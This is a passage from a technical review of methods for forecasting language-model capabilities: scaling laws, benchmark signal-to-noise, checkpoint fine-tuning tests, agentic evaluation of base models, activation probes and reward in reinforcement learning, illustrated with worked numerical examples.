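where $N$ is parameters and $D$ is tokens. On held-out runs, which were either the largest or had the highest ratio (160), its error was 6.4%. Another extension covers programming tests in which a model gets $k$ attempts at each problem and one correct program is enough. It forecasts the success rate from compute and $k$ together, with an error of 7.9%. This is closer to a serious attempt at elicitation than a single try, though the models are still base models.

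Compute doesn't measure data quality, so each new training mixture needs its own fit. When the group trained models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight general tests, but the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. The method also can't forecast an ability that small models don't yet show, because it requires them to beat guessing by 5 points.

### Choosing between datasets

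An error of 4 points would be acceptable for many plans, but it may make a forecast useless for choosing between two datasets that lead to final scores 2 points apart. Magnusson and colleagues are unusual in having checked such choices directly. They trained models on each of 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU-hours. The corpora include popular web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different filters or without code. Because they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on every corpus, they know how each alternative choice would have turned out.

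Ranking the corpora by the test scores of 150-million-parameter models identifies the better corpus in about 80% of pairs and uses about 2% of the compute of the target models. The alternative is to train models of several sizes on each corpus, fit the two-step method to each set of results, and choose the corpus with the highest forecast. The group tried eight versions of this approach, including one that predicted accuracy directly from compute, and none gave better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

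In principle, the curves should have an advantage when one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. No ranking at a single small size can get that pair right, but a fitted curve might. The trends did seem to cross often, though Magnusson's group found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Fitting probably didn't help because it adds errors of its own. In the earlier example, a 5% error in the loss moved the forecast by nearly 5 points, and a separate error for each corpus would scramble the order of corpora with similar scores.

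Decisions between corpora improved steadily with more compute, and intermediate checkpoints ranked corpora as well as finished models that had used the same compute. This is encouraging for early tests, since losses from the middle of a run can be misleading. The compute needed varied by benchmark. ARC Easy was predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target, HellaSwag needed much more than ARC Easy, and BoolQ results were almost useless for prediction until the target runs were under way.

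The group needed the least compute to make decisions when it changed how it scored the small models. It still ranked the finished 1-billion-parameter models by accuracy, but ranked the small ones by the average probability they gave to the correct answer, which is closely related to task loss. With this measure, decisions on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP were over 80% accurate with 0.01% of the target's compute, enough to train a model of about 10 million parameters on a billion tokens. On the programming tests, where small models' pass/fail scores are all close to zero, the change raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%.

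However, a small model's probabilities may reflect something other than skill. For small models, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. A model cannot score well on a test by making every option more likely, so the total may mostly indicate whether the corpus contains the kind of text that the questions come from. Nearer the target's compute, accuracy and measures that penalise probability on the wrong options worked better than either. The ranking seems to depend first on what a model has read and later on its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

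The method failed on two mathematics tests. No measure of the small models ranked the large models by accuracy much better than chance. The small models' probabilities ranked the large models by their probabilities with over 80% accuracy, but the large models' probabilities did not translate into correct solutions. A developer who checked only that task loss carries over from small to large models would have been too optimistic about mathematics.

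Magnusson's group's result supports using task probabilities rather than raw accuracy in very small models. But they did not compare these measures with loss on general text, so it is unclear whether general loss would have worked equally well for choosing the corpora.

### Signal and noise in a benchmark

Heineman and colleagues asked why some benchmarks preserve the ranking of small models and others don't. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training. To check whether it reflects variation between training runs, they trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialisation or data order. They found that scores also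 varied more between these runs on benchmarks with noisier final checkpoints.

Suppose a group of small models scores between 30% and 33% on benchmark X, with an average of 31.5%, and scores fluctuate between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. On benchmark Y, the same models score between 25% and 35%, with an average of 30%, and the standard deviation between checkpoints is 1 point.

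| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 / 31.5 = 0.095 | 0.15 / 31.5 = 0.0048 | 20 |
| Y | 10 / 30 = 0.33 | 1 / 30 = 0.033 | 10 |

Models' scores are far more spread out on Y, but X ranks the models more reliably. If two models' true scores differ by 1 point and each model is measured once, X will almost never rank them in the wrong order, while Y will do so about 24% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. HellaSwag resembles X, with closely bunched scores that fluctuate little, and ARC Challenge resembles Y.

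Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone was related to decision accuracy in Magnusson's models, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. The ratio therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the variance in decision accuracy between benchmarks. It can't account for all of it, because it only measures whether small models rank in a repeatable order. If corpus A is reliably better for small models and corpus B for large ones, even a very precise test of small models will consistently lead to the wrong choice.

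Noise also matters for numerical forecasts. Over 30 tasks, Heineman's group found a correlation of 0.65 between the noise in the final checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model and the error in forecasting its score. If a score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast that lands within 1% is partly luck. Bhagia's group had earlier reported a correlation of 0.82 in their ladder between the noise in task loss and the sigmoid's error for the 7-billion-parameter target. That correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which had the most noise and the largest error of the ten tests.

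Heineman's group tried three ways to improve the ratio:

- **Changing the metric.** Replacing accuracy with the prediction error on the correct answer gave more reliable decisions and more accurate forecasts on a wide variety of benchmarks.
- **Dropping noisy parts of a test.** Some subsets of a benchmark had a better ratio than the full test and improved both decisions and forecasts, even with fewer than half of the questions.
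- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the mean score of several late checkpoints instead of the last one also brought consistent improvements.

Averaging is the easiest of these to apply to an existing run. In the example, averaging five checkpoints with independent errors would reduce the noise on Y from 1 point to 0.45 and raise Y's ratio from 10 to 22. Errors in neighbouring checkpoints are rarely fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Dropping questions needs more care, because a subset chosen for its statistics may no longer test the ability the developer wants to measure.

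### When tasks have no clean trend

The successes so far involve fairly short lists of benchmarks, mostly well-behaved ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to a larger collection, the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues (2024) had tested models of different sizes. They checked how often performance $y$ follows the simple relation

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

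where $x$ is the loss on validation text. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, had a close fit. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit, or had no trend at all.

The choice of validation text also changed the conclusions. In the same data, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama (another public corpus) followed the same curve for HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code from a collection of programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the validation text reversed which corpus looked better. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses general loss to choose training data, because no validation text is neutral.

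Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task could show different trends in different studies. They compared ten tasks that Gadre's and Magnusson's groups had both used, measuring every model's loss on C4, and the trends differed on three. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which had used fewer answer options. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in Magnusson's models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

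Later work addresses part of this criticism. The 39% figure counts a task that jumps as a failure because the relation is not linear. A sigmoid can describe a jump, though, and Bhagia's checkpoints mostly followed one sigmoid for each test. Heineman's remedies should help with tasks that only fluctuate. Krajewski's group cite the criticism and report that all twelve of their benchmarks scale smoothly under a single training recipe. But they chose popular benchmarks, and they concede that mixed collections such as BIG-Bench may still produce steps or reversals. A curve that only rises cannot describe a task on which larger models do worse. Lourie's group say that better methods may overcome the difficulties, and that until then researchers have to confirm a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

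### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

If every small model is guessing on a task, the trend in their scores doesn't help predict how larger models will do. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning small models on the task. Weaker models rose above chance with fine-tuning than with a few-shot prompt, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker ones did. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to predict how capable a model must be to beat chance with only a few-shot prompt.

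Suppose a model needs 3 billion parameters to succeed at a task after training on 10,000 examples, and 6 billion after training on 1,000. If the required size keeps doubling with each tenfold cut in data, it will be 12 billion with 100 examples and about 24 billion with the ten that fit in a prompt. A developer whose largest model has 6 billion parameters could then forecast that performance from a prompt will jump at about 24 billion, before training a model that large.

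The group tested the idea on benchmarks where larger open models had already gained the ability, so that they could check the forecasts. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have it. The ladder forecasts further ahead, to models with 80 to 200 times as much compute, but for tests on which small models already make progress. Developers have since begun to use brief fine-tuning while building models, as with the checkpoints of ZGCM-1 (2026), but without a law for when an ability will appear. Patel's group (2026) avoid fine-tuning and look for the information in a model's predictions along expert-style solutions.

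### Which measure to extrapolate

If only the scale changes, the choice between these measures does not matter much. In models trained by one recipe, Krajewski's group found that accuracy was closely related to task log-probability, general evaluation loss and the Brier score ($R^2$ above 0.95 for each). Du's and Qin's groups likewise found that models of different sizes trained on similar data followed a single curve. General loss is a reasonable choice in this case because it is easy to forecast and the developer already has it. Raw accuracy also works once small models score clearly above chance, at least for forecasts over small increases in scale.

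General loss is the least reliable of the three measures for comparing training datasets, since the result can depend on the validation text. When the small models' accuracy is near the floor, the best measure to start with is their task loss, or the probability they assign to the right answer. Its advantage shrinks as the small models approach the target model's size, and accuracy eventually predicts better. A developer who can run a series of increasingly large experiments should therefore probably switch to accuracy as the models grow.

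Forecasts of mathematical ability depend heavily on whether the small models already have some of it. Magnusson's small models were not useful for ranking corpora for mathematics. Krajewski's group forecast GSM8K scores to within about 10%, but they used larger models, trained them on text that was one-tenth mathematics, and fitted the law only to models that had already begun to solve the problems.

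## Checkpoints of a single large training run

The checkpoints of a large training run are the most direct evidence of what the finished model will be able to do. They have the same size and architecture as the finished model, so developers don't have to extrapolate from a smaller one. But developers change the training procedure during a run, and some of these changes raise or lower the loss or the test scores without a matching change in ability.

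### Learning rate and data mixture

The loss drops when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint saved before then looks worse than a model that finished training on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects test results.

The researchers trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. They tested all four on six multiple-choice benchmarks, then fine-tuned each one on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH columns show the share of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

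| Model | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The checkpoints trailed by only 0.3 to 0.4 points before fine-tuning, but by 2.5 to 8.6 points afterwards. The checkpoint at 40 billion tokens even did worse on MATH than the one at 20 billion, so a developer who relied on this test might have concluded that training was harming the model. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since these are single runs with very low scores. Still, brief fine-tuning clearly doesn't remove the problem. A developer can avoid it by comparing only checkpoints with the same learning rate, or by lowering the rate on a copy of each checkpoint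 before testing it.

Changing the data mixture causes a different problem. The training loss is an average over the sources in the mixture,

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of tokens from source $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on that source. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.5 on web pages and 1.0 on code. On a mixture of 80% web pages and 20% code, its training loss is 2.2. If the developers switch to equal shares, the loss drops to 1.75 although the model has learned nothing. Training losses from before and after the switch are not comparable. Measuring loss on a fixed validation set solves this, but the result then depends on the choice of validation text, as Lourie's group found. Longer training documents can also lower the loss, since the model has more preceding text to draw on.

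A new data mixture can also make test scores jump. During the training of 801-30B, described in *No Second Run*, the share of web text fell from 48% to 23% after 7 trillion tokens, and more books, papers, and questions with answers were added. The average benchmark score had barely moved for almost 90,000 steps, but it rose from 60.76 at the last checkpoint before the change to 64.05 only 15,000 steps later. Some of this was probably a real gain, because the score after fine-tuning also rose, from 66.83 to 69.62, even though the later checkpoint got half as much fine-tuning. A curve fitted to loss or test scores from the earlier checkpoints could not have predicted the jump.

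### Scoring a checkpoint on expert solutions

Patel and colleagues wanted a signal that changes as smoothly as loss but relates to a particular task. Their method never asks the model to solve anything. It has four steps:

1. Take a question and a worked solution, written by a person or by a stronger model.
2. Give both to the checkpoint in a single pass. At each token of the solution, the checkpoint assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
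3. Calculate ten statistics for each token from these probabilities. They include the usual penalty, $-\ln p$, the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, whether that token is among the top one, two, three or five guesses, and how widely the model spreads its probability.
4. Average each statistic over the solution, giving some tokens more weight than others.

For a statistic $m_t$ and a weight $w_t$ at token $t$, the result is

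$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weights can be set in eight ways, such as by how rare a token is or how uncertain the model is about it, so the ten statistics give 80 measures.

The weights can change which checkpoint looks better. In an invented example, a solution consists of three common words, each weighted 0.2, and one rare technical term, weighted 0.9. Checkpoint A's top guesses match all three common words but not the term, while checkpoint B's match the term and two of the common words. Both match three tokens out of four, but A's weighted score is 0.6/1.5, or 0.40, and B's is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. When Patel's group had to pick a single measure for ranking reasoning models, their procedure most often chose one of this kind, which counts top guesses and gives rare tokens more weight.

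The group ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three strong open models wrote the solutions. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the models' scores. The best single measure, chosen using other tests, reached 0.54, a combination of three measures reached 0.78, and a weighted sum of all 80 reached 0.81.

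Most of the improvement over loss therefore comes from combining measures, and the weights have to be learned from models with known scores. In each trial, the group learned them from four of the tests and 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two tests. About eleven of the 18 had already been used to learn the weights, and with 80 weights fitted to so few models, the procedure may partly have learned which models are strong in general. Loss on web text is also a weak baseline here, because post-training changes how well a model predicts ordinary web pages.

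The second experiment used very small models to predict how the 25 corpora of Magnusson's group would rank by the test scores of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on them. One measure checks whether the expert's token is among the top five guesses and gives common tokens more weight. It ranked more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly with about 0.001% of the target model's compute. Ranking the corpora by the small models' test accuracy took over 10% of the target's compute, roughly 10,000 times more, to do as well.

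That factor of 10,000 is relative to raw accuracy. Magnusson's group had already needed only 0.01% of the compute on several benchmarks when they used the probability of the right answer. The two studies use different yardsticks, but the new measure's advantage over task probabilities is probably far smaller than 10,000. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that they selected among their 80 measures after the fact, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

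Only the third experiment follows a single run, the OLMo run mentioned earlier, which produced the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. The group fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and used them to predict final accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, about 18 times as far into the run. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with medians calculated from the published errors.

| Forecast based on | Mean error | Median error | Largest error | Best method on |
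|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 5 tests |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 5.7 | 13.1 | 3 tests |
| Compute alone | 5.5 | 4.7 | 12.9 | 2 tests |

The new measure beat loss on seven of the ten tests and cut the average error by more than half. On average, loss was a slightly worse predictor than the number of training steps alone.

However, the curves for loss and expert solutions convert a measurement into an accuracy, and the group seems to have applied them to measurements from the final checkpoint. A forecaster at step 80,000 would have to predict those measurements first. Patel's group tested such predictions separately, extrapolating less far. From the first 350,000 steps, they predicted their measures at about four times as much compute, and were off by 3% of the range over which the measures had moved. All of these results come from one model family, and the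 accuracy forecasts don't cover hard reasoning tests.

### A test or a better-chosen loss?

Patel's method uses questions from a specific task, as a test does, but like loss it measures how well the model predicts text that somebody else wrote. One of the 80 measures, the average penalty with equal weights, is the task loss on the worked solution, and the others vary the statistic or the weights. It therefore makes more sense to group the method with task loss than with behavioural signals.

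Unlike a behavioural test, Patel's method never requires the model to continue from its own mistakes. When a model writes a solution itself, an error in the third line affects everything after it. In Patel's method, the model always predicts the fourth line from the expert's correct third line, so it could predict each step well and still rarely complete a solution on its own. The method also requires expert solutions, but it can use them for tasks that are expensive to grade, such as those that require a laboratory or an expert jury.

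Calculating the loss on better text is not always enough to rank models well. Patel's group compared their measures with rBridge, an earlier method that calculates the loss on a strong model's reasoning and gives more weight to the tokens that model was sure of. rBridge had been the best method for ranking Magnusson's corpora with little compute, but on the 18 reasoning models its correlation was only 0.33, slightly below that of web loss. This kind of loss can evidently rank models that differ only in their training corpus, but it can fail when they differ in almost everything.

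### Fine-tuning checkpoints during a plateau

The developers of 801-30B tested more directly how capable a checkpoint could become with post-training. They fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on a small set of 6.33 billion tokens, nearly all of it mathematics, science and code in equal parts, and then evaluated them. They had first checked the set by using it to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model of the same size. The resulting model beat Qwen's own post-trained version on 10 of 13 benchmarks. This shows that the brief fine-tuning can produce a capable model, but not that it ranks checkpoints in the same order as full post-training would.

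Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the base model's benchmark average stayed near 61 while its score after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the average fluctuated around 65 while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A developer watching only the benchmark average might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was working.

*No Second Run* also reports the rank correlation between the checkpoints' base scores and their fine-tuned scores. It was 0.796 for 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens and 0.438 for 10 later ones. The developers treat the groups separately because they fine-tuned the earlier checkpoints for two passes over the data and the later ones for only one.

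The paper does not compare these figures with the simplest possible predictor, the training step. In both groups, ranking the checkpoints by step alone gives a much higher correlation with the fine-tuned scores, calculated here from the paper's published scores.

| Checkpoints | Ranked by benchmark average | Ranked by training step (calculated from the published scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 13, steps 63,000 to 210,000 | 0.796 | 0.963 |
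| 10, steps 225,000 to 345,000 | 0.438 | 0.964 |

Ranking the checkpoints by training step, with later ones assumed to be better, would have been more accurate than ranking them by their average score on 22 benchmarks. Among the six checkpoints from the first plateau, the benchmark average tended to rank better checkpoints lower, with a correlation of −0.55, compared with 0.90 for training step (also calculated from the published scores). There are only six checkpoints, and their benchmark averages are all within 0.65 points of each other, so their order may be mostly noise.

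Training step predicted so well because the model kept improving as training continued. If a fault had started to damage the model at step 180,000, the step count would still have risen, and only a measurement of the model could have revealed the damage. More training can also do harm without any fault. In *EvoLM*, 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on more than 160 billion tokens got worse at some tasks outside their fine-tuning domain. The fine-tuning test provided evidence that the 801-30B run was still worth continuing, which the step count cannot do.

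The paper doesn't give the training losses of the 23 checkpoints, so it is unclear how loss would have compared. The learning rate was constant over the whole period, and in the first group the data mixture was too, so the loss probably fell fairly steadily and would have ranked those checkpoints about as well as the training step did. If so, loss would have beaten the benchmark average, though not necessarily the fine-tuning test.

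The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so they can't say how much scores would vary with another random seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. They also tested the fine-tuned checkpoints on 13 benchmarks and the base checkpoints on a different set, so the fine-tuned scores may have kept rising partly because their benchmarks left more room for improvement. Testing the base checkpoints on the same 13 would have helped to check this. The developers have not yet published a full post-training of the model, so nobody knows which checkpoint would have produced the best final version.

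801-30B sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and its developers tracked how unevenly each layer used them. In layer 15, the imbalance rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, before the benchmark average flattened. The developers suggest that such a measurement could be used to detect approaching saturation while scores are still improving. But scores after fine-tuning kept improving between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, so the imbalance may have predicted a plateau in the benchmark average rather than in what the model could do after fine-tuning.

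The cost of the fine-tuning test was modest. The 23 checkpoints received 36 passes over the data in total, or about 228 billion tokens, which is roughly 2% of the tokens in the whole run. A single short fine-tuning run can still mislead if some checkpoints learn faster than others. For comparisons between different models, the developers therefore fit a learning curve,

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

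where $s(N)$ is the score after $N$ steps of fine-tuning, $b$ is the score at the first measurement, $N_0$, and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in fine-tuning. Suppose that one model has $b$ = 40 and $k$ = 5 and another has $b$ = 35 and $k$ = 10. The first looks better until fine-tuning is ten times as long as at $N_0$, and worse after that. The developers leave the use of such curves on checkpoints of one run to future work.

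### Agentic tasks before post-training

Many of the abilities that developers care about most involve long sequences of actions, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Tests of these abilities normally assume a model that follows instructions and uses tools in a prescribed format, which a base model has not learned to do. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, propose a method called ASAP that avoids fine-tuning. It presents the task as a document for the base model to continue:

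- The document is a log of somebody's work on the problem, in which plain text records the thinking and tags mark the commands and their results.
- Another model has already written the first three steps, which show how the log works without giving away the solution.
- The base model writes the next thought and command, the test software executes the command and adds the result to the log, and this repeats for up to 30 steps.
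- If the model submits its work without changing any code, or repeats the same command, it receives one short hint. If it then makes the same mistake again, the attempt ends.

The format has a large effect on the score. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software issues, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33% with this format and 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format. Without the three opening steps, it solved 24%. A low early score may therefore reflect the test's design more than the model's ability.

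Qin's group applied ASAP to nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model, making eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the percentage-point gains on ASAP with those on an average of conventional benchmarks over the last third of each training stage.

| Training stage | Gain on ASAP | Gain on conventional benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General text | 2.23 | 0.25 |
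| 2. Better data, falling learning rate | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| 3. First agentic data, longer documents | 4.35 | 0.09 |
| 4. Still longer documents | 1.10 | −0.13 |

The researchers conclude that ASAP is more sensitive to continued progress in agentic ability. This is convincing for stage 3, but the gains in stages 2 and 4 are small. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints would be about 0.7 points in stage 2 and 1 point in stage 4, so either gain could be due to chance. Scores on conventional tests rose substantially only in stage 2, which shows how the learning rate and the data mixture affect them.

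The logs show why a score changes, which can't be determined from a single success rate, let alone a loss. Between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 2, the share of the model's commands that were valid rose from 80% to 97%, but it still solved only 10% of the problems, so it had learned the command format before it learned to solve the problems. After stage 3, it edited code and tested its changes more often, and it solved 27%.

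The score at the end of stage 2 would have been far too low as a forecast. The jump came with new training data and longer documents, which the earlier checkpoint could not have reflected. The evidence about post-training is also limited. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and found that their order on SWE-bench Verified did not change. Four models would keep the same order by chance one time in 24, and the researchers call the result only a consistency check.

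Fine-tuning did narrow the gap between models. It raised the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7.4% to 19.6%, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only from 34.2% to 37.5%. Much of the weaker model's initial gap must have come from trouble with the task format rather than a lack of ability. Full post-training can also widen a gap. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 scored 34.2% and 37.7% on ASAP, but the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 49.4% and 74.0% with a standard test setup. An early test can therefore rank two models correctly and still be a poor guide to how capable either will become.

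### Predicting success from activations

Running thousands of attempts on every checkpoint takes time. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) try to predict the results from the model's activations instead. They have a checkpoint answer each training question eight times and record its success rate. They then train a small transformer, the probe, to predict that rate from the activations in every layer of the checkpoint as it reads the question. For a new question, the checkpoint only has to read it, and the probe estimates how likely the checkpoint is to answer correctly.

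The researchers judge the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model can answer than to one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5. On an OLMo-3-7B checkpoint at step 800,000, the average over six tests was 0.789 for the probe and 0.580 for a prediction from the model's log-likelihood. Ordinary training loss can't rank the questions because it has one value for the entire checkpoint. Evaluating a checkpoint with the probe took about 3 minutes instead of 47. For models that write long chains of reasoning, the probe was over 200 times faster.

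A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.751 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.778 for one trained at step 1.4 million. On a second model, Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.743 at the end of the run. The probe needs the later checkpoint's activations, so it can't be used at step 200,000 to predict what the model will be able to do at step 1.4 million, although Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting later performance from earlier checkpoints. Howe's probe did give advance warning of an ability, because it detected a component that had to form before the ability could appear.

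A probe can also have a high AUROC without detecting changes in the model. If hard questions stay hard throughout training, a probe that has learned to identify them will keep ranking questions well. In an experiment that hints at this problem, Liu's group damaged the OLMo checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights.

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Score predicted by the probe |
|---|---|---|
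| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The model lost over 20 points, but the probe predicted a loss of 6. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.760 after the heavier damage. A developer using the probe would have seen that something was wrong but underestimated the loss. Monitoring a run seems to require an occasional ordinary test alongside the probe.

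### Designing tests for early checkpoints

Only some tests work on early checkpoints, but developers can choose or design ones that do. In 2024, the FineWeb team, which built a large web corpus, chose benchmarks for its small experimental models by checking that scores rose steadily during training and varied little between models trained on different samples of the same data. Heineman's group later quantified a similar idea with a signal-to-noise ratio.

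A competition at NeurIPS 2025 asked participants to design such tests for scientific knowledge. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers and winning teams, reports that standard science benchmarks give little information about models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion tokens. On MMLU, the smaller models do no better than guessing.

Much of this problem comes from asking the model to answer with a letter, a format that Bhagia's group also avoided with small models. As a baseline, the organisers used a variant of MMLU that compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answers as continuations of the question. On this variant, models that score at chance when asked for a letter show a clear learning curve, and larger models do better than smaller ones.

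The organisers supplied checkpoints of six models, in three sizes and two architectures each, and withheld some others for scoring. Entries received a weighted score:

- **Signal quality (50%)** rewards a learning curve that rises steadily and fluctuates little.
- **Scientific content (40%)** is the average gap between a model trained on scientific data and one trained only on web pages.
- **Ranking consistency (10%)** is the share of later checkpoints at which the better of two architectures is the same one as between 100 and 200 billion tokens.

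HellaSwag scored zero for content because it tests common sense, and the models trained on scientific data did no better on it. Without the scientific component, it would have looked excellent, since its curves are smooth even for small models. SciQ, a set of science questions, did well on every component, but 82% of its questions contained the answer word for word. The organisers excluded such questions from all entries.

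Of 128 registered teams, 12 submitted at least one valid entry. One of the winners, Team Morai, started from the variant of MMLU and replaced accuracy with

$$s = \ln P_C - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P_i$$

where $P_C$ is the probability of the correct answer and $P_i$ are those of the $n$ wrong ones. If two models both give the right answer 0.6, the one that gives less to the wrong answers scores higher. This metric addresses the weakness that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in measures that ignore the wrong options. It achieved an overall score of 0.72. The team then kept only the half of the questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most between the first and last checkpoints, and the score went up to 0.80.

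Selecting questions because models improved on them almost guarantees a rising learning curve, at least for those models. The withheld checkpoints offer some protection against this, but they belong to the same small group of models. The team also found that the filter tends to remove questions with long answers, so the remaining test may cover a narrower range of knowledge.

A more serious weakness of the scoring is that a test can score 0.6 out of 1 without measuring what a model can do. Suppose a test returned the number of tokens a model had trained on. Under the published formulas, it would get full marks for signal quality, because the number rises steadily, and for ranking consistency, because the two architectures would always tie. The organisers would have kept such a test off the leaderboard for its lack of scientific content. A smooth curve is convenient for a developer, but it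 doesn't show that a test can predict which model will be better.

Only ranking consistency directly measures prediction. It makes up a tenth of the score, covers one pair of architectures at each of three sizes, and includes only base models. A test designed to forecast final capability would instead be scored mostly on whether, and how early, it identifies the runs that end up more capable after the same post-training.

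## Reinforcement learning, where the training score is a reward

Reward often doesn't measure the same thing throughout training, unlike pretraining loss on a fixed validation text, where the model always has to predict the same words. An agent that trains by playing against itself meets a stronger opponent whenever it improves, so its win rate can stay at 50% while its skill grows. If a second model scores the answers, the score can rise while the answers get worse. Reward is most like a test when a program can check the answers and developers measure it on problems kept out of training.

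### Self-play and transfer tests

In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player with rating $s_A$ playing against one with rating $s_B$ should win a share of games equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If an agent improves from 1,000 to 2,000 points while playing against its latest copy, the two ratings are always equal, so it wins half of its games throughout training. Against a copy saved when it had 1,600 points, the finished agent should win 91% of its games. A match against an old copy is a simple behavioural test that can measure progress when the reward stays flat.

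Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders got a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Nothing rewarded the agents for using the boxes and ramps lying around, but they learned to do so in six phases:

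1. Seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
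6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The reward shifted when one team gained an advantage, but it didn't measure how capable either team had become. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Baker's group tracked the phases by watching the games, measuring how far the agents moved objects, and counting how many objects they locked. The group had thought that the fourth phase would be the last.

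Baker and colleagues expected that watching agents play would become impractical in larger environments, so they proposed transfer tests. They fine-tuned the hide-and-seek agents on separate tasks that required navigation, construction or remembering objects that were out of sight. On some of these tests, the agents learned faster or reached better final performance than untrained agents and agents trained only to explore, but the differences were "not drastic". Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled for fine-tuning to bring them out easily. The skills may instead have been less general than the agents' play suggested, and the test results don't show which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues used the tests to compare training methods rather than to forecast how a run would end.

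DeepMind's XLand project made separate tests a larger part of its method. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned many different tasks in a simulated 3D world. The researchers tracked progress by normalising the scores on each task and taking percentiles across tasks, and they redefined this measure as the agents improved. Like a win rate, a measure of this kind can fall even when an agent hasn't got worse, because it depends on how well other agents do. If an agent scores 8 and the best score so far is 10, its normalised score is 80%. If a new agent then scores 16, the old agent's normalised score drops to 50%.

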